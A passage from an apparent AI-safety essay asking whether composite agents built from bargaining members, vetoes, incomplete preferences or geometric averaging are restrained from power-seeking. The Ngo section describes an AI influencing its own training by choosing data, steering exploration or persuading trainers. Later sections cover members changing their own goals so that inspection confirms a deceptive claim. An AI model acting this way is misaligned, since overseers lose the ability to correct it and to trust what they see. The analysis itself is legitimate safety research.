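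Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which trades they will be able to make later. Thornley replied that an agent can treat the first step as a gamble. Suppose that after taking the nursery, the agent will be able to take the timber yard with probability t. If it plans to do so, the libraries member can expect

4(1 − t) + 7t = 4 + 3t libraries.

This is more than five if t is greater than 1/3. Both members then want to take the nursery, even though they may end up with only four libraries. If t is less than 1/3, the members disagree, so turning the nursery down is not a dominated choice.

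If an agent doesn't know that the timber yard might become available, it may miss out on A+, but it won't know that it has, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. A designer with more foresight than the agent might still want to complete its preferences, but a designer could equally want to leave them incomplete.

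Completing the preferences might not help the designer either. Suppose a myopic agent has to choose between A and B. It is equally likely that choosing B would lead to an improved A and that choosing A would lead to an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the probability that it follows a dominated strategy is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever the value of p. Giving the agent a fixed preference for one option would only help if the designer expected one of these situations to be more common than the other.

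Wentworth pointed out that this defence is weak because Thornley's agents don't mind having their preferences completed. Thornley accepts that this is a serious limitation. The usual reason for an agent to resist a change of goal is that it would later make choices that look worse to it now, but filling a gap in its preferences needn't have that effect. Thornley's argument therefore removes one pressure to complete preferences but doesn't give the agent a reason to keep them incomplete.

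The underlying dispute is still open. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that money pumps can justify every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness.

### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023) gives formal support to Thornley's side in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and proves that agents with incomplete preferences can be invulnerable by following a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality.

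The rule extends one for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Bradley's rule, an agent eliminates every option that it likes strictly less than some other option. It then eliminates any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as one it has eliminated. Petersen applies this test to plans and adds a condition about past preferences. At each point, the agent takes the plans that are acceptable now, drops any that it earlier liked strictly less than another of them, and follows any plan that is left.

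The results depend on several assumptions. The agent's preferences can be incomplete, but they must not form a cycle that includes a strict preference. The agent must have precise probabilities, and must know which choices it will face or assign probabilities to the possibilities. If it makes a new forward plan at each step, the chance of an event must not depend on what it plans to do afterwards. Petersen removes this condition for agents that reason backwards from their final choices. The guarantee is weaker for a myopic agent. If there is no uncertainty, its preferences never force it into a sure loss, but it can still miss a gain.

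Petersen also considers what he calls trammelling, in which repeated choices reduce an agent's freedom until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. He argues that this does not happen when the agent has foreseen its choices or assigned them probabilities, though he describes this argument as conceptual rather than formal. Some trammelling can occur when the agent meets options it had never considered.

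Petersen proves a limit on trammelling for options that fall into separate classes, where the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. The best option in each class always remains open. A committee's options usually don't divide up this way. Both members may prefer seven gardens and seven libraries to five of each, and also prefer nine gardens and six libraries to five of each, but disagree about which of the two improvements is better. Petersen also proves a result that covers this committee, as long as chance plays no part. The agent's choice stays open among options that it cannot rank against each other, if no other option beats any of them.

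Wentworth objected in the article's discussion that Petersen had only moved the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that one choice does not reveal a preference. An agent that picks B over A+ once might pick A+ over B the next time, which an agent that strictly preferred B would not do.

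Another participant argued that an agent does not need real parts to gain from an internal bargain. It could notice that its incomplete preferences are compatible with several complete rankings, then trade these off against one another to acquire more resources without doing worse by any of them. Petersen answered that no such bargain could improve on his rule. The participant replied that this was because an agent following the rule already behaves as if it had made the bargain. They disagree about whether this amounts to completing the agent's preferences, but on both accounts, incomplete preferences do not keep the agent from acquiring resources that every ranking favours.

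### How much the vetoes still prevent

The table compares the rules when only the nursery is within reach and when the agent knows that it can go on to take the timber yard. It lists the number of gardens first and libraries second.

| Rule | Nursery only | Nursery, then timber yard |
|---|---|---|
| Veto on each trade | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Contract, signed earlier, that waives both vetoes | 8 and 4 | 7 and 7 |
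| Thornley's rule for sequences | 5 and 5, or 8 and 4 | 8 and 4, or 7 and 7 |
| Veto on whole plans | 5 and 5 | 7 and 7 |

Thornley's rule preserves the gaps in the agent's preferences but not the restraint the vetoes provided. When members disagree, the agent chooses arbitrarily instead of staying where it is. It might take the nursery when the libraries member gets nothing in return, or take the nursery and then stop before the timber yard. Incomplete preferences therefore don't restrain an agent unless it also tends to stay at its default.

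The last rule in the table keeps that tendency by applying the vetoes to whole plans. The agent chooses an undominated plan that leaves no member worse off than the default. If the number of plans is finite, at least one such plan exists, because either the default is undominated or some undominated plan improves on it for at least one member without harming the others. Dynamic Strong Maximality lets the agent choose freely among acceptable plans, so the agent can use this rule to break ties. But if the members are real parts of the agent, the gardens member still has to stick to the agreed plan when the timber yard comes up.

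An agent can thus avoid dominated choices, keep its preferences incomplete and still refuse acquisitions that harm a member. But this protection weakens as the agent gets more opportunities. Suppose each opportunity is equally likely to resemble the nursery or the timber yard, and taking one of each benefits both members. The chance of having at least one of each is one half with two opportunities and more than 99 per cent with ten. Vetoes restrain an agent most when it has few opportunities and can't plan across them. A more capable agent is likely to have more opportunities and plan further ahead, though it would still refuse any plan that harmed a member without compensation.

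## Whether bargaining and geometric agents are more restrained

Vetoes restrain an agent by keeping it at the status quo. Some writers hope that agents whose members bargain, or whose choices follow a geometric average, would act but still compromise, keep their agreements and avoid extremes. Such agents might still take a neighbour's property, depending on what the agent averages over and who takes part in the bargain.

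### Two averages in one theory

In his essay series *Geometric Rationality*, Scott Garrabrant (2022) uses the title as a name for techniques that tend to maximize a geometric average or, equivalently, an expected logarithm. The two are equivalent because logarithms turn products into sums and keep positive numbers in the same order. His examples include Nash bargaining, which averages over members, and Kelly betting, which averages over chance outcomes.

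The series opens with *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022), which derives Nash bargaining from a thought experiment in which you forget which member you are. You then maximize

w₁ log E[u₁] + w₂ log E[u₂],

where w₁ is the chance that you are the first member and E[u₁] is that member's expected utility, measured from an agreed zero point. The average over members is geometric, but the average over chance, inside each E, is the ordinary one.

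Suppose the agent has 10 units, a garden costs one unit and a library costs five. With equal weights and a zero point of no buildings, the agent spends five units on each member and buys five gardens and one library. Garrabrant proves that the utilities can always be rescaled so that the agent's choice has both the highest total and the best result for the worst-off member. Here, each garden counts as a fifth of a point and each library as one point. Every plan that spends all 10 units then scores 2 points in total, but only the plan with five gardens and one library gives each member 1 point.

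He contrasts this with two characters from children's television. Cookie Monster gets enormous utility from every cookie, so an agent that maximizes the sum of utilities gives him nearly everything. Oscar the Grouch enjoys almost nothing, so an agent that maximizes the lowest utility spends nearly everything on him. Neither can dominate a Nash bargain this way, because multiplying a member's utility by a billion doesn't change which option the bargain selects. This is a form of restraint, since a member that wants expansion can't take over the agent's budget just by wanting it intensely.

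Suppose a bettor has 100 dollars, can bet either way on a coin at even odds, and believes that heads has a 60 per cent chance. Staking everything on heads gives the highest expected wealth, but a Kelly bettor stakes only 20 dollars. Garrabrant explains this amount as a bargain between two possible future selves. The self who will see heads owns 60 of the dollars and bets them on heads, while the self who will see tails owns the other 40 and bets them on tails. The two bets partly cancel, leaving 20 dollars on heads.

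Both techniques can therefore be treated as bargains, but between different kinds of members. Each of the bettor's future selves cares only about the money in its own future, whereas a member that wants gardens cares about gardens in every possible future, weighted by probability.

### A gamble for 1,000 units

Suppose an agent with 10 units can gamble for 1,000, keeping just 1 if it loses. If its two members value every additional building equally and split whatever the agent has, each has five buildings now. With a probability p of winning, each can expect

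½ × (1,000p + 1 − p) = ½ × (1 + 999p).

This is more than five if p is greater than 9/999, or about 0.9 per cent. Above that threshold the gamble raises both members' expected utilities, so it raises the Nash product and neither member would veto it. They would accept a 1 per cent chance of winning, even though they would be left with half a building each 99 times out of 100.

An agent that maximizes the geometric average of its stock over chance outcomes accepts only if

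1,000^p × 1^(1 − p) > 10,

which requires p to be greater than one third. The number of members makes no difference to this calculation. Bargaining among members therefore brings no caution by itself. If each member cared about the logarithm of its number of buildings, the bargaining agent would also hold out for one third, but the caution would come from the members' own attitudes to risk.

Caution about gambles also doesn't amount to restraint towards others. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a neighbour will raid the agent and leave it with 1 unit. The geometric average of its stock is then

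10^0.8 × 1^0.2 ≈ 6.3,

so it would give up as many as 3.7 units to be safe. The bargaining agent would give up only 1.8.

| Choice | Nash bargaining, members with linear utility | Geometric average of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance of winning at which it gambles | 0.9% | 33.3% |
| Most it would pay to prevent the raid | 1.8 units | 3.7 units |
| Takes 10 more units at no risk or cost | yes | yes |

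If disarming the neighbour is the cheapest way to be safe, the more cautious agent has the stronger motive to do it.

Over a long series of bets, caution also helps an agent accumulate resources. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) notes that maximizing the growth rate of wealth differs from maximizing its expected value. Over 100 rounds, a bettor with the 60 per cent coin that stakes a fifth of its money each time will typically see 60 heads and finish with about 750 dollars. A bettor that stakes everything each time has an expected wealth of about 8 billion dollars, but it will be broke unless all 100 tosses come up heads. The cautious agent is therefore much more likely to survive and become powerful.

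Both kinds of agent keep wanting more resources, however much they have, as long as any member does. If the agent already had 10,000 units and could gamble for a million, keeping 1,000 if it lost, both thresholds would be the same as before. The agent stops wanting more only if all its members do, for example if the gardens member is content with 20 gardens and the libraries member with 20 libraries. This is less likely when there are more members. If each of five members independently had an even chance of being satiable, all five would be satiable only one time in 32.

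### Garrabrant's case against independence

A Kelly bettor maximizes expected utility, where its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, as Garrabrant has acknowledged. But an agent that averages geometrically over members can violate expected utility theory's independence axiom, which requires that a preference between A and B stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome C.

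Garrabrant rejects the axiom with an example about a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob might also get a job in California that he would like much more than either, while Alice would find California about as good as Boston. Their utilities might look like this:

| City | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
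| Boston | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| California | 20 | 2 | 40 |

If California is not an option, Boston gives a higher product than Atlanta. Now suppose Bob has an 80 per cent chance of getting the California job, and the couple must decide in advance where to go if he doesn't get it. If Boston is the fallback, Bob expects 16.8 and Alice 2, for a product of 33.6. If it is Atlanta, Bob expects 16.2 and Alice 2.2, for a product of about 35.6. They choose Atlanta, because Bob already does very well if he gets the job.

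The usual objection is that someone could exploit them. Once the job fell through, a stranger could offer to let them switch to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant replies that they would decline, because they are following a policy they judged as a whole before they knew what would happen. On this view, fairness can depend on what would have happened in other possible futures.

One of the two main objections readers raised in the comments was that the couple could satisfy the axiom if their joint utility function treated "Atlanta after the job fell through" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" as different outcomes. This works, but relabelling outcomes can make almost any pattern of choice satisfy the axiom, so the axiom would then rule out very little.

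The other was that Bob could promise to compensate Alice if they ended up in Boston, which might leave both better off than the Atlanta plan. Garrabrant agreed that they should maximize the sum of their utilities if they could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate. He had chosen a large decision because compensation would be difficult. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* argues that a model can easily leave out the option of side payments. When Alice and Bob divide a set of tokens, for example, it may be better for Bob to take them all and pay Alice a fair share of their value in money. If a composite agent's members settle disputes this way, they have a shared reason to want money or something like it.

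The dispute over independence is about how to share out good and bad luck. It has little bearing on how much the agent wants, since the couple moves to California whenever it can, regardless of which fallback it chooses.

### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, makes a broader case for composite agents in *Coalitional agency* (2024). He had earlier argued that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematic, until they converge on maximizing something very simple. He calls the result a "squiggle-maximizer", after the idea of an AI that fills the universe with some trivial pattern. *Coalitional agency* considers how an agent's existing goals might prevent this convergence by protecting themselves from being absorbed into one simple goal.

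Ngo assumes that an agent's goals act like members that understand their situation and look after their own interests. He also assumes that the wish to simplify the agent's goals is one more party to the bargain and doesn't automatically win, and that outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position but do not dominate the agent's behaviour. Under these assumptions, even an unsophisticated goal could keep its influence if it secured a place early. Ngo compares this to the way his childhood goals still affect what he does.

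Ngo accepts that all three assumptions are open to challenge. It is debatable whether AIs understand their own situation, let alone whether parts of them do, though he finds this more plausible for a part as large as a whole worldview. Training might also change an AI's goals without giving them any chance to bargain. Ngo suggests that an AI could influence training by choosing or creating the data, controlling what it explores or thinks about during training, or persuading the people in charge to change the process. Nothing outside the agent enforces bargains between its goals, either. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past commitments can expect its future self to break its present ones, so many agents might settle on keeping their commitments. He describes the whole picture as speculative.

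Even if Ngo is right, the survival of several goals isn't evidence of restraint. An AI that protects its goals by choosing its training data or persuading its trainers has gained power over its own development. The resulting agent might be less single-minded than a squiggle-maximizer, but it would also be harder for people to correct.

Ngo's point about keeping bargains is more hopeful. He honours the wishes of his younger selves partly because he gives up little by doing so now that he has more resources, and he hopes AIs will treat humans in a similar way. He also warns against wishful thinking. A past self has a special claim on its successor, because the successor would want the same treatment from its own successors. Humans would need a comparable claim on an AI.

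### Whether selection favours coalition-builders

A commenter on Ngo's essay made the stronger claim that evolution favours entities that build and join coalitions over entities that seek power. On this view, defensive coalitions will spot power-seekers early and destroy them, so disaster is not the default outcome of advanced AI. The commenter cited the Persian and Roman empires, which often let conquered communities keep their customs and religions, though a footnote limited this to communities that surrendered.

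Supporters of this view also point to biology. Ants and termites make up about 2 per cent of insect species but most insect biomass, and humans account for roughly half the biomass of large animals. All three owe much of their success to large-scale cooperation. But most of the other large-animal biomass is livestock, which is numerous because of humans but has little control over how it is treated. Critics have replied that groups of cooperators, from cells to tribes, generally formed in competition with other groups. If so, selection for cooperation within a group is compatible with selection for power over outsiders. The original commenter conceded that a coalition of superintelligent AIs might respect human values no more than humans respect those of ants.

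A bargain protects the parties to it, so an agent needs a reason to include outsiders. One possible reason is that they can harm it, but outsiders included for this reason get less as the agent becomes more powerful. Suppose the agent and its neighbour hold 20 units between them, and a fight would leave the agent with 12, the neighbour with 2 and the other 6 destroyed. Nash bargaining with the fight as the fallback splits those 6 units evenly, giving the agent 15 and the neighbour 5. If the agent became strong enough to finish a fight with 19 units and leave the neighbour none, the bargain would give the agent 19.5 and the neighbour 0.5.

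Outsiders may also have leverage over the agent's members. Ngo suggests that a member aligned with humans could gain influence because it could warn humans about the other members, even if it never did. This would work only while humans could act on the warning.

An agent might instead have a member that cares about outsiders for their own sake. Suppose one member wants gardens and another wants the neighbour to keep its 10 units. The first member's zero point is no gardens, and the second's is nothing left for the neighbour. If the second member has weight w, an agent that maximises the geometric average leaves the neighbour 20w units, up to all 10. At a weight of 0.1, it leaves 2 units and takes 8. An agent that maximises a weighted sum would take everything at any weight below one half.

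This is the strongest case for expecting geometric agents to be more restrained. In a geometric agent, a little concern for the neighbour gives it a little protection, whereas in a weighted sum it may give none. Bargaining from the present situation would protect the neighbour completely, since any theft would leave the second member below its fallback. But if no member cares about the neighbour, and the neighbour can't make theft worse for any member, neither rule protects it.

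### Whether merged agents become expected utility maximizers

A rival view is that bargaining between members is temporary, because members that can merge efficiently will create a single expected utility maximizer and hand over their resources to it. Omohundro's argument would then apply in full to the merged agent.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that specifies the form such an agent must take. Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, summarizes it this way: if the collective has a utility function, and prefers one option to another at least weakly whenever every member does, the function must be

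U = b + a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + …,

where b is a constant and none of the weights a₁, a₂ and so on is negative. In other words, it must be a weighted sum. The theorem assumes that both the members and the collective maximize expected utility. It doesn't show that the collective ought to, which is the point Garrabrant disputes.

A commenter on Ngo's later work gave an argument for that missing step. Two merging AIs would reject any outcome if another was better for both. Because they can use lotteries, the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form an area with no dents in its outer edge. A straight line can touch any point on that edge without cutting through the area, and the line's slope gives weights at which that point maximizes the weighted sum of the two utilities. Any efficient outcome could therefore be chosen by some expected utility maximizer.

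This works well if the edge is curved. Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 cakes, and each one's utility is the square root of the number they get. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Alice about 6.9 cakes and Bob about 3.1, and a small change in the weights moves the division only slightly.

In 2025, Ngo used a version of the example in which each person's utility is proportional to the number of cakes. The edge is then straight, so the merged agent gives every cake to whoever has the higher weight, just as the weighted sum built only gardens. With equal weights, the agent is indifferent between all the ways of dividing the cakes, so Alice and Bob can't use a weighted sum to guarantee an even split. They could toss a coin to decide whose goal it will maximize, but the loser would then have a strong reason to back out. If the loser couldn't back out, the merged agent would pursue only the winner's goal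 with both people's resources.

One reader objected that people whose utilities really were proportional would accept lopsided outcomes. Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 units to spend on cakes, and it is equally likely that Alice's will cost 1 unit each and Bob's 1.25, or the reverse. If they split the money evenly, each person gets either five cakes or four, for an average of 4.5. If they spend everything on whoever's cakes are cheaper, each gets 10 cakes half the time and none otherwise, for an average of five, so both would agree to this in advance.

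Ngo replied that this deal works only under ideal conditions. Each person has a reason to misstate the costs, and whoever learns that they will get no more cake has a reason to break the agreement. An ally of Alice's could also sell the pair cheap pies on the condition that Alice eats them, which would draw Bob's resources towards her. Ngo thinks agents that can't guarantee each other's honesty will prefer procedures that each of them does best by following. His model is dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. The members of such an agent might vote, take turns, or each control one type of decision. They would accept some waste to avoid giving one party power over the rest, as democratic countries do.

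The disagreement depends on how well the parties can verify each other's goals. In one proposal, two AIs jointly supervise building a successor, check its code, and then transfer their resources to it. Ngo thinks this would help if the code contained an explicit utility function, but not if the AIs were neural networks whose goals nobody could read. Another participant suggested that AIs might learn to reveal their internal workings to each other verifiably.

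If they do, greater cooperation could mean less restraint. Members that trusted each other completely could merge into an efficient maximizer of a weighted sum of their utilities, while members that did not would keep separate controls and waste some opportunities. Competition might favour the merged agents. One commenter worried that other agents, including humans, would feel pressure to simplify their own goals to join a winning coalition. Ngo agreed that simple, readable goals make mergers easier, citing companies that aim to maximize shareholder value. He was still hopeful, because most existing agents don't want their goals simplified and could coordinate to resist the pressure.

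### When pooling benefits every member

Ngo has since helped develop a formal theory of when members gain from forming a composite agent. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) treats an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what the agent predicts and what it favours. If member i gives outcome o a probability of Pᵢ(o), its welfare from that outcome is log Pᵢ(o). Lee, Kondor and Ngo chose this measure because training a language model typically means maximizing the log-probability of its training text.

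The composite's distribution P is a logarithmic pool, which is a geometric average over members that has been rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ / Z.

Here β₁ and β₂ are weights that add up to 1, and Z does the rescaling. A member benefits if its expected welfare is higher under P than under its own distribution. The difference is its welfare gap:

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

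Lee and colleagues prove that with only two possible outcomes, members with different distributions can't all gain. Suppose one member gives the first outcome an 80 per cent probability and the second member gives it 60 per cent. With equal weights, the pool gives it about 71 per cent. The second member gains, but the first member loses because its favoured outcome has become less likely. If the members favour different outcomes, both lose.

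With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. Suppose the members are considering a garden, a library and a park with a reading room. The table gives the members equal weights and compares the logarithmic pool with a linear one, which takes the ordinary average of their probabilities.

| | Gardens member | Libraries member | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park with a reading room | 79% | 79% | 90% | 79% |
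| Garden | 20% | 1% | 5% | 10.5% |
| Library | 1% | 20% | 5% | 10.5% |
| Expected welfare of each member | −0.554 | −0.554 | −0.528 | −0.839 |

Each member gives the other's favourite building a low probability, so multiplying their probabilities reduces the weight on both buildings and increases it on the park. The linear pool makes both members worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never help one member without hurting another, whatever the number of outcomes. They compare linear pooling to picking a member at random and letting that member decide the result.

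Logarithmic pooling doesn't always help either, because for some sets of members, no choice of weights lets every member gain. A member can also gain from joining a group while one of that member's own parts loses, so agreement among members doesn't guarantee agreement among their parts.

These results are about compatibility between members, and the welfare in them does not measure resources. In the example, the highest welfare either member could have is log 0.79, about −0.236, which it would reach if the park were certain. Doubling the agent's stock of units could not raise welfare above that. A member's welfare gain is measured against its own distribution, rather than against what it could achieve by acting alone, so a gain doesn't mean that the member has become more able to get what it wants. Because almost any distribution can be split into many sets of members, finding a set that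 fits a neural network doesn't show that the network contains those parts. Lee and colleagues likewise caution that their components need not correspond to identifiable mechanisms in a trained model.

The theory also applies regardless of what the members agree on. If the shared outcome were seizing the neighbour's units instead of building a park, pooling would raise its probability from 79 to 90 per cent, and both members would count as better off.

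## The view that rivalry inside an agent drives expansion outside

Under Nash bargaining, a member's share depends on what it would have if the bargain failed. A member that could manage well alone gets more for staying, so each member has a reason to want resources of its own. On this view, the members of a composite agent keep acquiring resources as leverage over one another, and much of the harm falls on outsiders.

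Suppose two members are about to divide 100 units. Before they do, each can acquire outside holdings, which it would keep after a break-up but which are useless while the agent stays together. If the members hold h₁ and h₂, Nash bargaining gives the first member

50 + ½(h₁ − h₂).

Each unit a member holds raises its share by half a unit and lowers its rival's by half a unit. If a unit costs 0.4, acquiring it pays whatever the rival does. Suppose each member can reach 20 such units on a neighbour's land. After costs, the members end up with:

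| | Second member acquires none | Second member acquires 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First member acquires none | 50 and 50 | 40 and 52 |
| First member acquires 20 | 52 and 40 | 42 and 42 |

Each member therefore spends 8 to acquire 20 units. Their shares stay at 50, and the agent now holds 40 units that neither member wanted for their own sake. An agent with one goal would have left those units alone. The neighbour loses nothing if the 0.4 per unit is a payment it gladly accepts, but it loses all 40 units if the 0.4 is the effort of taking them by force.

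The motive grows with the number of members. If n members share equally and a break-up would leave each on its own, an extra unit of outside holdings raises its owner's share by 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten members. The motive is also stronger for junior members. If two members have bargaining weights of 0.9 and 0.1, an extra unit is worth 0.1 to the senior member and 0.9 to the junior one. If acquiring a unit means giving up 0.4, only the junior member gains by doing so.

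A member will spend more on leverage if the units spent come out of the common 100 before the division. With two members, each then loses only half of what is spent, so it will spend up to 1 unit for each unit of leverage instead of up to 0.5. With ten members, each would let the agent spend up to nine common units to gain one unit of leverage for itself.

### Threats as leverage

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to players who choose their own fallback. Each player commits to a threat to carry out if the talks fail, and the two then bargain from the outcome those threats would produce. In equilibrium, neither player could improve its bargained result by changing its threat (*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, 2023).

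A threat can strengthen a member's bargaining position even if carrying it out would hurt that member. Suppose a break-up would leave each of two members with 20 units, but the first could wreck a shared workshop on its way out, leaving itself with 15 and its rival with 5. The rival would lose 15 units and the first member only 5, so the threat raises the first member's share of the 100 units from 50 to 55.

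In this theory, the members still reach an efficient agreement and nobody carries out a threat. Only the members' shares change, so the theory by itself predicts neither seizure nor waste. Expansion follows when a member has to acquire something before it can make its threat.

The rival also has to believe the threat. Once talks had failed, the first member would lose 5 by wrecking the workshop, so it would have no reason to do so unless something bound it to. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find this much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can offer contracts as they go. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (2007), they allowed for a small chance that either party stubbornly follows a fixed strategy. As that chance shrinks towards zero,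 the division approaches the one that Nash's theory of threats predicts, so leverage can matter in a long relationship as well as in a single negotiation.

### Hold-up and ownership

The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore based their theory of ownership on a related problem called hold-up. Suppose the first member could spend 6 units improving the workshop, which would add 10 to the common stock. If the members divide the stock afterwards, the first member gets back only 5, so it doesn't make the improvement. A contract to repay it would help, but the members may not be able to describe every worthwhile improvement in advance.

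Ownership can partly replace the contract. If the first member owned the workshop and could leave with it, the improvement would also raise that member's fallback by 10. Its share would then rise by the full 10, so it would make the improvement. But the second member would gain nothing from improving the workshop, because the owner would receive the whole benefit in the bargain.

The main prediction is that members will forgo useful improvements and dispute who owns what the agent already has. Hold-up can push a member to seek resources outside the agent if an outsider owns something, such as a second workshop, that would strengthen the member's fallback. Companies also buy suppliers to avoid being held up by them, but an agent with one goal would have the same reason to do that, so internal rivalry isn't the cause.

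### Spending on arms

Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas and other economists have modelled rivals that divide their resources between producing things and arming themselves. The arms can represent lawyers or lobbying as well as weapons. In *Bargaining versus Fighting* (2006), Skaperdas stresses that spending on arms changes both what each side would get from a fight and what is left to share.

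How much rivals arm depends on the bargaining rule. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, studied two sides that claim the same land and can either fight for it or divide it. They compared the egalitarian rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the equal-sacrifice rule, which places each side the same distance below the best result it could hope for. When the two sides are alike, they arm most under the egalitarian rule and least under equal sacrifice. Under the egalitarian rule, one side's arms reduce the surplus that both sides share, while the side that bought them gets the benefit.

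The egalitarian rule never gives a member a reason to oppose growth, but it gives members the strongest motive of the three rules to spend resources on improving their fallbacks.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, added Nash bargaining and trade. In their model, two countries each turn part of their resources into arms and contest whatever remains. In a war, the winner takes everything, and a country's chance of winning equals its share of the arms. In a settlement, the countries divide the resources, make different goods and trade them. If each starts with 10 units and the goods are moderately distinct (an elasticity of substitution of 2), their formulas give:

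| Way of settling the dispute | Each country's spending on arms | Each country's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| War | 5 | 5 |
| Egalitarian rule | 3.3 or 0 | 13.3 or 20 |
| Nash bargaining | 2 | 16 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0 | 20 |

In this model, the egalitarian rule has two equilibria, one with arms and one without. Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, however large the gains from trade. Equal sacrifice leads to no arming when the gains are large enough, because the best result each side could hope for then no longer depends on how a war would go.

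These models predict waste inside the agent. They contain no outsider, and the rivals make arms from their own resources, which leaves the pair with less in total. An outsider would become a target if it owned materials the rivals needed. The rivals could also use their arms against it, except for those each needs to deter the other.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos add that, over longer horizons, countries that cannot commit to future divisions may have to arm again before each one, whereas a decisive victory could free the winner from arming at all. War can then become attractive even though it destroys the gains from trade. A member of a composite agent might similarly try to eliminate its rival. If it succeeded, the agent would have only one goal, and the original argument for power-seeking would apply to it.

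### Drawing on a common stock

Members can also compete by taking from the resources they share. Lane and Tornell (1999), in *The Voracity Effect*, modelled an economy with weak institutions in which several powerful groups can all draw on the same capital. They found that a windfall, such as a rise in export prices, increases what the groups extract by more than the windfall and so reduces growth.

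A simple version of the mechanism shows how this can happen. Suppose two members share a stock that grows by 10 per cent a year. Each can also move resources into a private store, which grows by only 6 per cent but is out of the other's reach. If the other member withdraws 4 per cent of the common stock each year, what the first leaves there grows by 10 − 4 = 6 per cent, the same as in its private store. Neither then gains by changing its withdrawals, and the common stock grows by

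10 − 4 − 4 = 2 per cent.

Suppose the return on the common stock rises from 10 to 11 per cent. Each member can now withdraw 5 per cent before its rival would do better to move everything into private storage. Total withdrawals rise from 8 to 10 per cent, so growth falls from 2 to 1 per cent despite the higher return.

With five members and the original 10 per cent return, each member withdraws 1 per cent by the same reasoning, which leaves growth of 5 per cent. Lane and Tornell likewise found that spreading power among more groups leads to faster growth. In the outside-holdings example, by contrast, more members meant a stronger motive to acquire, so the number of members alone doesn't determine how harmful rivalry will be.

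Tornell and Lane's *Are Windfalls a Curse?* compares governments under unitary and divided control. A government under unitary control spreads the benefit of a temporary windfall over time. When several claimants control spending, their voracity works against this smoothing, and the country's external balance can worsen. A divided agent may therefore be worse than a unified one at turning an acquisition into lasting power.

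This waste also falls on the agent itself, because its members are raiding their own stock. The prediction changes if the stock belongs to someone else. Suppose a neighbour's wood would yield 10 units of timber now, or 16 if left to grow for some years. An undivided agent planning to take the wood would wait. Two members that could each act alone would both cut now. If one expected the other to wait, it could get 10 by cutting first instead of 8 by waiting and sharing. If it expected the other to cut, it would get 5 by joining in and nothing by waiting. The neighbour therefore loses the wood sooner, along with any chance that the agent would have changed its mind.

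### Misreporting or changing goals

A member can also improve its position by lying about what it wants. Suppose two members divide 100 units and each one's utility is the square root of what it gets, so that additional units matter less and less. Nash bargaining gives each 50. If the first member convinces the second that it values every unit equally, the rule picks the x that maximizes

x × √(100 − x),

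which gives the first member about 67 units and the second 33. Nash excluded such lies in 1950 by assuming that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences.

But full knowledge doesn't stop a member from changing what it wants. Ngo raised this possibility in 2025 in response to the proposal that two AIs jointly supervise the building of a successor. One AI might claim that it gets very angry when it doesn't get cake. Even if this was a lie at first, the AI might rewrite itself to make it true, and an inspection of its code would then confirm the claim. Such anger could also make threats credible, since a member that really wanted to wreck the workshop after failed talks would need nothing else to make it follow through.

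The defender of the proposal replied that the merger should be based on each AI's original goals, not on those it reports or even those it currently has. The two could agree on a way to find these original goals, perhaps by reconstructing how each AI was trained. He thought a superintelligent AI would probably have a good guess at them anyway. Ngo doubted this, because an equally intelligent opponent can put as much effort into deception as the AI puts into detecting it. Records of how an AI behaved when it was less capable might not help either, since an AI whose goals have sincerely changed can look much like one that has become better at hiding them.

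Lying about goals takes nothing from outsiders, but changing those goals can. If both members in the example rewrite themselves to value every unit equally, they are back to 50 each, but both are now much more willing to take risks to expand. Members with square-root utilities would want at least a 7 per cent chance of winning before accepting the gamble that turns 10 units into either 1,000 or 1, while members that value every unit equally would accept any chance above 0.9 per cent. Bargaining can thus reward members for becoming harder to satisfy, even if none of them started out wanting to expand.

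### Ways to remove the motive

The first objection to the view is that members that put effort into arms, hidden stores and deception have less left for dealing with the outside world. In the voracity example, the shared stock grew by 2 per cent a year, when an undivided agent could have achieved 10 per cent. Even in the outside-holdings example, both members ended up worse off, so they have a common interest in preventing that outcome.

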